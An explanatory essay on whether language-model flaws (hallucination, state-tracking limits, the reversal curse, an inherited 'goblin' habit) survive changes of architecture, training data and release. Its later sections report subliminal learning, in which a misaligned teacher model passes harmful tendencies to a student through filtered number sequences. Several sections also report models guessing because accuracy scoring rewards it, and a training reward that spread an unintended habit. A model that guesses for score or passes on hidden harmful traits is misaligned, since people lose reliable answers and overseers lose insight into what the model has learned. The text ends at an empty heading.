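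Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

The first row is ordinary accuracy, and it is the only one in which the guesser wins.

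Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their safeguard had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain from any question where its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 42% in GPT-5's case. A developer judging by accuracy, the usual score, would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

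These incentives can persist through any change of architecture, because developers use the same tests to choose between architectures. A new kind of network that guessed well would score higher than one that abstained when unsure. But people chose the scoring rule, unlike the limit on unseen birthdays, so they could make a targeted repair by changing it, without waiting for a new model.

Critics doubt that better scoring would be enough. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) blames the architecture, arguing that incentives can reduce guessing but cannot ground a model in the world. The objection has some force, since a penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. But it does not affect the lower bound, because even a system with an excellent grasp of the world couldn't work out a stranger's birthday. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* makes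 the narrower criticism that calibration does not correct a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong. Such a model could be confidently mistaken and would answer under any scoring rule.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Its design compares obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, so the model is about equally able to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

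### A limit that comes from the network

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, studied a flaw that does depend on architecture: difficulty with state tracking, which means following a series of changes and working out the final result. For example, someone might put five balls in a row, swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and ask where one of them ended up. Following variables through a computer program or possessions through a long story can require the same ability.

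A person can do this one swap at a time. Several people working in parallel could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of rounds however long the text is. Unless there is a shortcut, some sequence of swaps will be too long for it. Some puzzles do have a shortcut. If the only change is flipping a light switch, the order doesn't matter, and you only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even.

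Complexity theorists widely believe that no such shortcut exists for five balls. TC⁰ is the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve at a fixed depth, and NC¹ is a class that allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Earlier work had shown that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, and the ball problem is among the hardest in NC¹. This limit on transformers therefore depends on the unproved conjecture that the two classes differ.

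State-space models update a running summary as they read, but Merrill and colleagues proved that two common types, S4 and Mamba, have the same limit, so switching to either would not remove the flaw. At each step, these models multiply the summary by a matrix and add something from the new token. S4 uses the same matrix every time. Mamba's matrix depends on the token, but it is diagonal, so it can rescale each number in the summary but cannot swap two of them. Products of such matrices are easy to compute in parallel, which makes the models fast to train but also keeps them within TC⁰.

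The researchers also trained networks on rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90% accuracy. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The recurrent neural network, an older design that passes its summary through a non-linear function at every step, needed only one layer at every length tested.

### Two ways round the limit

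Changing how a model runs can be enough to escape this limit. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each token becomes part of its next input, so the number of successive computations grows with the length of the reasoning. For example, the model can record the positions of the balls after every swap. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough to solve the hardest problems in NC¹. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with no limit on their written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

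Kalai and colleagues give an example of a related flaw that reasoning removed. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The tokenizer splits the word into D, EEP, SEE and K, so the network doesn't receive every letter separately. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, spelled the word out and counted correctly, although the tokenizer and the base model were the same. But reasoning takes time and computation, and a user who selects an immediate answer doesn't get its benefit.

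The other way around the limit is to change the recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues described two such changes in 2024. The first adds a non-linear function at each step, which turns a state-space model back into a recurrent network and makes it harder to train in parallel. The second avoids that problem by letting the whole matrix depend on the current token, and one layer of this kind learned the five-object task. *M²RNN* (2026) uses the non-linear option and stores its running summary as a matrix instead of the usual list of numbers.

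*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the updates linear. The model has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, using a design called Gated DeltaNet. At each step, Gated DeltaNet multiplies the summary by α(I − βkkᵀ), where I leaves the summary unchanged, k picks out a direction, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. If k represents the difference between two entries, the original layer can only shrink that difference. The researchers replaced β with 2β so that the layer can also reverse it. Reversing the difference while leaving the sum unchanged swaps the two entries. The change is tiny, but the researchers report that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use the design without it, so a customer who switches from a transformer to one of those hybrids may get recurrent layers that lack this improvement in state tracking.

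The attention layers in a hybrid make up for the recurrent layers' weakness at exact recall. The researchers proved that a hybrid can also solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

### Possible failures and actual ones

None of these proofs shows how often a flaw occurs in use. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The paper's bound applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training data, but customers may ask mostly about well-known facts or mostly about obscure ones. Two products with the same base model could therefore have very different error rates.

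The state-tracking limit concerns the worst case over arbitrarily long sequences, and most users don't ask about thousands of swaps. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers often avoid the problem by looking back through the text. If a story mentions near the end that Carl has the coin, the model can find that sentence without following every earlier exchange. The difficulty also depends on how the task is written. Merrill and colleagues proved that tracking a chess game is hard when each move gives only the starting and finishing squares, but noted that it may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece.

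A proof that a network could solve a problem also does not show that training will find the solution. In the 2024 experiments, transformers and Mamba also needed extra layers for an easier task that lies within TC⁰. The researchers could not tell whether these networks were unable to represent a fixed-depth solution or failed to learn one. Olmo Hybrid can represent code problems that the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, provably cannot, but it did not score higher on every coding test. After its final stage of base training, it scored 32.4 on a group of coding tests, against 30.9 for Olmo 3, but on a separate coding test that the developers had not used while building Olmo 3, it scored 16.8 against 17.7.

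## Experiments that change the architecture or the data and hold the rest fixed

Proofs rarely show whether a particular redesign removes a flaw in practice. Comparing successive releases, such as DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4-Pro, doesn't show this either, because developers change many things at once.

The most direct way to find a cause is to compare two models that differ in one respect. If both have the same training text, the same tokenizer and about the same number of parameters, but only one uses attention, then a difference in their errors comes from the architecture or from chance. The opposite experiment keeps the architecture and changes the data. If a flaw persists when the architecture changes but disappears when the data changes, waiting for a new architecture is a mistake. Models that differ in exactly one respect are rare, and training large models for comparison is expensive, so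 most of these experiments use small ones.

### Replacing attention

A common explanation of hallucination is that attention retrieves whatever the context makes available and has no step that checks whether it is true. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this with two existing series of models. Pythia models are transformers and Mamba models are state-space models, but both series use the same tokenizer and the same training data, a public collection of text called the Pile. This gave five pairs of similarly sized base models, the smallest with 130 to 160 million parameters and the largest with 2.8 billion.

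The researchers asked the largest pair of models 200 obscure factual questions without giving them any text to consult. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. This is roughly what one would expect from the lower bound on hallucination, since both models had the same gaps in their training data. But with both scores so close to zero, a difference between the models would be hard to detect. On 111 easier facts, the Mamba model recalled more than its Pythia partner in every pair, by 103 to 95 in the largest pair and 97 to 27 in the middle one. So the finding that recall failures stay the same without attention holds for obscure facts but may not hold for familiar ones.

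The easier facts were part of a second test, in which the researchers planted a false statement in a text and asked about it. For instance, a text might give Sydney as the capital of Australia among unrelated true statements. The facts covered capitals, currencies, chemical symbols, authors, painters and planets. Each false statement appeared at the beginning, middle and end of a 9-line text and a 31-line text, for 666 items per model. The table gives the Pythia figure first and the Mamba figure second.

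| Pair (parameters) | Facts recalled without a text, of 111 | Repeats the falsehood, 9 lines | Repeats the falsehood, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 5 / 15 | 55.3% / 44.4% | 38.4% / 36.9% |
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 99.4% / 77.5% | 94.6% / 50.8% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 98.8% / 91.9% | 97.3% / 70.9% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 98.2% / 26.4% | 96.4% / 29.4% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 99.7% / 93.7% | 95.5% / 76.3% |

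The smallest models often failed to repeat even a true statement from the text, so the researchers did not interpret that pair. In the other four pairs, the transformer repeated the falsehood more often than the Mamba model in every comparison. With the longer texts, the Mamba models gave the true answer on 20 to 68% of items, while the Pythia transformers did so on at most 4.2%. Four transformers from other series (three Qwen2.5 models and SmolLM2) repeated the falsehood in at least 98.8% of the longer texts.

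The larger Mamba models could usually use information given in the text, so poor reading probably doesn't explain why they ignored the false statements. When the researchers planted true statements about facts that a model had failed to recall unaided, the 790M model answered 14 out of 14 correctly, and the 2.8B model 7 out of 8. The 370M model managed only 43 of 57, against 68 of 70 for its partner, so poor reading may explain part of that pair's gap. Differences in recall don't fully explain the gap between the 2.8B models. When the researchers counted only facts that both could recall, Pythia still repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 longer texts and Mamba in 210.

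Sadi and colleagues caution that the two series also differ in other parts of the network and in their training settings, so they can attribute the effect to the family of models but not necessarily to attention. The texts were artificial and in English, and the reading check on the largest Mamba model used only eight facts. Mamba may also read a planted line less reliably when it conflicts with something the model has stored, which would fit its weaker response to longer texts and to statements in the middle of them.

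The results also call for caution because each size has only one model of each kind. The 1.4B Mamba model repeated the falsehood far less often than the models just below and above it in size, which suggests that accidents of training matter a good deal. More importantly, two worked examples before each text instructed the model to answer only from the text, so repeating the planted statement was arguably the correct response. The experiment is good evidence that changing the architecture can alter how a model handles a false document, but whether that counts as removing a flaw depends on the use. A company whose product answers questions from its own documents would want Pythia's behaviour, while one whose product reads unreliable web pages might prefer Mamba's.

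Sadi and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the model fixed and changed one fact in its answer. They collected 111 answers in which one of three instruction-tuned models (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B) had stated something false and then built on it. Replacing the first false statement with the truth and letting the model continue cut the share of answers with further errors from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different falsehood worked about as well, so the drop doesn't show that the models knew the truth and were misled by their own first mistake. When the researchers asked for the fact directly, the models got only 2 of the 111 right, so a new architecture that could go back and revise its first words would rarely have had the correct fact to use.

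### Why models fail to reverse a fact

The reversal curse is the best-studied case in which researchers have changed both the architecture and the data. A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" in training often cannot answer "Who is Bob's wife?" The failure concerns facts stored in the model's parameters, and strong models can usually work out the reverse if the sentence about Alice is in the prompt. Small models may fail even then. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that a sentence-level architecture makes fewer of these in-prompt errors than GPT-2, but that is a different problem from recalling a fact learned in training.

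The usual training objective makes the flaw unsurprising. Predicting the next word of "Alice's husband is Bob" trains the model to produce Bob after Alice, but not Alice after Bob. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, make this precise for a one-layer network. They describe what the network stores as a table Y, where Y(A, B) is how strongly seeing B supports predicting A. Training from left to right on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) and leaves Y(A, B) unchanged. In the simplest version, where every entry starts at zero, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while that of the reverse answer stays at one divided by the vocabulary size (1 in 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens), however long training lasts.

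Masked diffusion models are instead trained to restore randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides. Given "A is B" with A hidden, the model must predict A from B, which is roughly what the reverse question requires. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is not a complete explanation, though many researchers have treated it as one. The blank comes before B in training but after it in the reverse question ("B is" followed by a blank). The model has never been trained on that arrangement, so something else must make the learning transfer.

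Their answer is that the network stores the fact separately from its position. B adds α × Y(A, B) to the score for A at the blank, where α is the attention weight from the blank to B. With the position encodings now in common use, moving B changes α but not Y. If B appears once and the model currently gives A probability p, the training loss changes with Y(A, B) at a rate of −α(1 − p). This rate is negative whenever the blank attends to B and p is below 1, so each training step raises Y(A, B). The reverse question can then use the same entry.

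It can do so only if the blank still attends to B when B is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two sides are positively correlated on average under rotary position encoding, the most widely used kind, with a correlation of at least 0.337 when B is up to 50 tokens away. The proof requires B to be equally far away on both sides and relies on a statistical assumption that nobody has established for real models. They also prove that a small training step on the stored entries for B lowers the error on both the forward and reverse questions.

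Experiments on one-layer networks fit the theory. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 10 tokens in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital, then tested them with the order reversed. The masked model found the right letter 43% of the time, and a left-to-right model never did. Changing only the position encoding lowered the masked model's score to 11.5% with learned absolute positions, which affect what the network stores, and raised it to 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds only a distance penalty to the attention score. A design choice that developers usually make for other reasons can therefore greatly affect this flaw, at least in a tiny network that learns by filling in blanks.

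Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned larger models on facts stated in one direction and tested them in both directions. On parent–child pairs and a set of general facts called T-REx, two diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion parameters correctly answered between 35% and 82% of the reverse questions, compared with between 0% and 16% for three left-to-right models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. These models differ in their original training as well as their objective, so this comparison isolates the effect of the objective less well than the one-layer experiment does.

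One of the left-to-right models, Qwen-3.5 4B, comes from a family that mixes recurrent layers with attention. It answered at least 99% of the forward questions on those two tests and at most 3% of the reverse ones, so the flaw remained even though the developer had replaced much of the attention. Changing what the model has to predict does help, but it may not help fully if the new model starts from an old one. Dream, one of the two diffusion models, began as a left-to-right model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that some of the old bias may explain its less consistent results.

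### Repairing it with different data

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that ordinary language models can escape the curse without seeing each fact in reverse, even if the left-to-right objective causes it. They kept the architecture and the objective, and added sentences to the training data that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice."

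A simplified example shows how this could work. Take a table with a row and a column for each of Alice and Bob. The forward fact requires the entry from Alice to Bob to be 1, and x is the untrained entry from Bob to Alice. Many tables fit the training data, but in the setting that Ma and colleagues study, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the table's singular values, and it is low when the rows resemble one another. With only the forward fact and zeros on the diagonal, the norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the reverse fact stays unlearned. The identity sentences set the two diagonal entries to 1. The norm is then √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the table with the smallest norm now includes the reverse fact.

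This is consistent with the result of Jeon and colleagues, whose proof for left-to-right models lets every entry of the table change independently. Ma and colleagues treat the table as the product of two matrices, as it is in a real transformer, so training on some entries affects others. Their proof also assumes that "wife of" and "husband of" point in exactly opposite directions inside the network, which is at best roughly true of real models.

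The method worked less well in a real model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. Training on the forward facts alone left accuracy on the reverse questions near zero, and adding the plain identity sentences did not help. Accuracy rose to about 50% when they rephrased half of the identity sentences as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. The result was also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names, and changing one training setting, the weight decay, could cut it from 55% to 12%.

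The repair also introduced a new error. Because the added sentences reward copying a name from the question, the model sometimes answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. With the plain wording, it did so about 60% of the time. The successful sentences may also contain more information than they appear to. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" never mentions Bob, but it trains the model to give Alice as the answer to a question about a wife. Somebody also has to write such a sentence for every relationship, which is feasible for a company's staff directory but much harder for a corpus of 45 trillion tokens.

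### Was the flaw removed or covered?

A person who learns that Alice is married to Bob has one fact and can use it to answer questions about either of them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) asked whether models that pass reversal tests also have a single fact that they can use in both directions. They compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that hide words. One was the training used for BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads in both directions. The other used an ordinary left-to-right model, but each training example contained a sentence with a word hidden, followed by the complete sentence.

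In the simplest test, the models saw 19,800 artificial facts in both directions and 200 in only one. After ordinary training, accuracy on the missing reversals was near zero despite the thousands of examples of reversal. The left-to-right model trained on altered examples reached 99.5%, and the BERT-style model reached 100%. In a test on invented celebrities, the two methods scored 45% and 86.4%, but the models differed greatly in size and origin, so these results are weak evidence of which method is better.

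The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three tests where they could try this. Both methods therefore seem to work by training the model to recover A from B as a separate task. A model that had learned a general link between "A is B" and "B is A" should still have answered some reverse questions correctly.

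Measurements inside the networks support this. If a model stored one fact for both directions, its internal activity should be more similar for a fact and its reverse than for two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the activity for the two directions stayed far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse, but it could not reliably tell that step from the step to some other fact. They conclude that the models store two separate entries. This evidence is suggestive, because the distance measurements cover only 20 facts and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link.

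This account is consistent with the shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe, although the two may seem to conflict. In their account, two word orders of the question that asks for A share one entry, Y(A, B). The question that asks for B uses a different entry, Y(B, A). Masked training fills in both entries, while left-to-right training fills in only one. In the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues, the reverse facts also occupy their own block of the table.

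Whether the flaw has gone therefore depends on how broadly one defines it. Masked training removes much of the failure to answer reversed questions, and the Identity Bridge removes some. But there is little reason to think that any of these methods has removed the broader inability to use a learned fact except in the ways the model practised. A fair test would ask something that no training example had prepared the model for, such as who Alice's mother's son-in-law is. The distinction doesn't matter to a customer who only needs reversed lookups, but a good reversal score doesn't prove that the model understands marriage.

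### What transformers and hybrids gain and lose

The largest closely matched pair in these experiments is Olmo 3, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid. Each has 7 billion parameters, and their tokenizers, training data and training recipes are nearly the same. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the probabilities that the two models gave to each actual next word in the same prose, code and markup. Li and Merrill both helped build Olmo Hybrid.

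The hybrid predicted most kinds of word slightly better than the transformer, but the gains were uneven. On average, it gave content words such as nouns and verbs about 3.9% more probability in relative terms (so 50% would become about 52%), and function words such as "the" and "of" 2.4% more. Its advantage was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones and almost disappeared when the text repeated an earlier phrase, probably because attention can retrieve the earlier phrase or the bracket that needs closing.

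Li and Merrill checked this with artificial passages in which 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler separated a clue from the word that depended on it. The hybrid was better at identifying which of two people had a certain attribute, a task where the transformer did worse than chance at some distances. The hybrid was also generally better at choosing "he" or "she" for a person whose role the passage had mentioned. But at every distance, the transformer was better at closing a bracket or tag.

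Average scores can hide differences between architectures. In a comparison of three 1-billion-parameter models (a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model), the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average error late in training. The recurrent model was better at predicting content words that did not repeat an earlier phrase. But when a word completed a repeated five-token phrase, the transformer and the hybrid, which both use attention, gave the right word 11 to 22% more probability than the recurrent model did. A developer who switched from the transformer to the recurrent model would therefore see almost no change in average error, but users who need exact copying of names or code would get worse results.

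Two architectures that score alike on a task may solve it in different ways. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to read a list such as "A 2 C 3 F 9" and give the value that followed a particular letter. With 32 pairs in the list, the best attention networks gave the right answer a probability of nearly 100%, and the best Mamba network gave it 90%. Two other state-space designs, Hyena and H3, reached only 30% and 2%.

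To find out how the networks did this, the researchers corrupted the relevant letter in the list, which ruined the answer, and then restored the network's original activity at one position at a time. In the attention networks, restoring the activity at the value brought the answer back. The network had evidently marked the 3 as "follows C" in one layer and looked it up in the next. In Mamba, restoring the value did nothing, and the answer usually came back only when they restored the activity at the final query. A single layer did both jobs with the help of a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task.

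Arora and colleagues then used a harder task in which the linked symbols formed a tree and could be far apart. Mamba matched or beat every other design. Without its convolution, it still assigned the right answer a probability of 93%, but it now used a two-layer method like that of attention. The weakness of state-space models at recall therefore depends on the task and on a component that a developer could change without calling the result a new architecture. The difference in mechanism also matters for repair, because a fix that edits what a transformer stores at the value would have nothing to edit in the ordinary Mamba network, even though both models give the right answer most of the time.

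A network that retrieves less reliably from its context will repeat fewer false statements, but it will also miss some true ones. The resistance to planted falsehoods that Sadi and colleagues found in Mamba may therefore be partly the same property as its weaker recall, in which case switching from attention would replace one flaw with another.

### From small models to large ones

The experiments on the reversal curse include both tiny networks and pretrained models, so they give some idea of how well results from one carry over to the other. The table shows accuracy on reverse questions with each remedy.

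| Remedy | Small network, artificial task | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion (Jeon and colleagues) | 34–56%, one layer | 35–82%, 7–8 billion parameters |
| Identity Bridge (Ma and colleagues) | All correct, one layer | About 50%, 1 billion parameters |
| Hidden words in left-to-right training (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | 99.5%, trained from scratch | 17–45%, 4 billion parameters |

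The tasks also differ between the columns, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. Each remedy helped in both settings, but the size of the benefit differed greatly between them, and both methods that kept the left-to-right model lost at least half their effect. The flaw carried over more reliably than the benefits of the remedies. Without a remedy, reverse accuracy was at or near zero in the one-layer networks and never rose above 16% in the larger left-to-right models on the parent–child and T-REx tests.

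Differences between architectures are harder to extrapolate. The hybrid's advantage on content words appeared at both 1 and 7 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But the share of longer texts in which Mamba repeated the falsehood went from 51% to 71%, 29% and then 76% as the models grew, which is too erratic to predict the next figure. The measured difference also depends on how difficult the test is. In a pilot with familiar facts and short texts, both 2.8B models repeated every planted statement, so there was no difference between the architectures.

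All of these models are small by commercial standards. DeepSeek-V3 is nearly 100 times the size of Olmo Hybrid. Sadi and colleagues say it is still open whether instruction tuning would make matched models trust their context more or less. The reversal curse probably does carry over to larger left-to-right models, because its cause is known and does not depend on size. Mamba's resistance to false statements has no such explanation yet, so anyone who wants to rely on it would need to repeat the test on the model they plan to use. That would take little computing power, since the test has only 999 short questions and Sadi and colleagues ran it on a single consumer graphics card.

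## How a model passes its flaws to its successor

Researchers trained the models in those comparisons separately. Commercial developers use their existing models to help make new ones, so a flaw can reach a successor even if the new network starts from random parameters.

A model can pass its flaws to its successor in at least four ways. The simplest is through reused training data. DeepSeek built V4's corpus on V3's, so any common error in the old text that the filters missed would have reached V4 too. Developers also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. They may have an older model grade a newer one's answers, which teaches the newer model to produce whatever the older one scores highly. And people publish model-written text on the web, where developers collect it for the next corpus.

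Outsiders can rarely tell whether a flaw was passed on in one of these ways, but OpenAI could explain why its models kept mentioning goblins because it could search its own training records.

### The goblin habit

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1's release, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words appeared in metaphors. One answer quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) called ovens "filthy little goblins". OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

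Mentions of "goblin" rose even more with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy added an instruction telling the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". It accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other ChatGPT responses. But a third of all mentions came from responses without the Nerdy instruction.

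The instruction could explain some whimsical language, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. For each training task, its researchers compared the model's attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, gave higher scores to the attempts with those words in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

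OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But as creature words became more common with the instruction during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. According to OpenAI, training doesn't confine a learned habit to the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some rewarded answers contain the habit, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit further. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

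OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The company then added a written instruction there for the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

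### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured how often the words appeared, how strongly they clustered in one personality, and which answers the reward favoured. It also measured their parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instruction, and found them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The 76.2% is a share of data sets, so it shows that the preference was widespread but not how strong it was.

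OpenAI presents the habit's spread from Nerdy training to everything else as an inference. The parallel rise supports it, but a second reward or a batch of examples that affected both settings could have produced the same pattern. The claim that old outputs carried the habit into GPT-5.5 is also an inference. GPT-5.5's training data did contain examples of the habit, but its training began before OpenAI removed the faulty reward, so the reward may have taught it the habit directly. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have had to train one model without the reward and another without the examples, and it reports no such experiment.

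*Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offers a more innocent explanation. "Gremlin" is an old aviation word for an unexplained fault, so a programming assistant might use it normally, and whoever wrote the Codex instruction may have mistaken this for a fixation. That could account for some of Codex's uses of the word. It doesn't explain why the use of "goblin" rose so much more than that of "gremlin", or why two-thirds of the uses of "goblin" came from one personality.

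OpenAI does not appear to have published counts for any model after GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether later models still have the habit. The only hint about GPT-6 in Mother Jones is Altman's joke that it would have "extra goblins". A useful test would count creature words with the Codex instruction removed, because the instruction could hide the habit. OpenAI published a command that removes it for GPT-5.5.

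A trivial flaw grew over several releases until people looked for its cause, which counts against the view that turnover in models will leave old flaws behind. OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on the network being a transformer, so any architecture that learned from the same reward and the same examples would probably have picked up the habit. But this is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish, and the flaw was unusually easy to count, so it doesn't show how often models inherit flaws.

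### Traits hidden in unrelated data

OpenAI could filter its examples because the word "goblin" was visible in them. Experiments suggest that a model can also pass on a trait through examples that show no sign of it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues published the main study in *Nature* in April 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the study's design.

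The researchers create a teacher by giving an ordinary model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by adding an instruction such as "You love owls." They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. A control student learns from numbers that the unmodified model wrote. They then ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

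The student trained on numbers from the teacher that favored owls mentioned owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% without that teacher, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through simple mathematics. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, according to Nature Asia, the publisher's regional site.

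The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the original theory of why a shared starting point should matter. In a simplified version, the teacher's parameters differ from the original model's by a small change d. Its outputs then differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student starts from the original parameters and trains to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of that direction with d is |Jd|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the training text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the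 guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities (2026)* summarises a later finding that the transfer of a trait from teacher to student depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the student's training prevents most of the transfer.

Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the number experiment in September 2026. They had to use open-weight models because OpenAI no longer offered the fine-tuning service used in the original study. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences. The effect was clear in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. It was strongest for politicians. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for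 the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals.

Inspecting the numbers would not have helped much. A classifier trained to distinguish ordinary sequences from those of a teacher model that favored pandas scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The Ministral result is more encouraging because it suggests that some models resist this kind of transfer. The researchers don't know why, so developers can't yet reproduce that resistance deliberately.

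Useful abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls (2026)*, a Qwen3.6 teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to general instructions. A student from the same base model trained on those answers and improved at counting letters by 16.8 percentage points. A Nemotron student, from a different base model, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

If hidden traits could pass only between models that share a base model, training a new base model would block them, which would support the turnover view. A new architecture would also block them, since its parameters could not match the old ones. But developers often build several releases on one pretrained base, and hidden traits could still pass between those releases.

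### Transfer between different models

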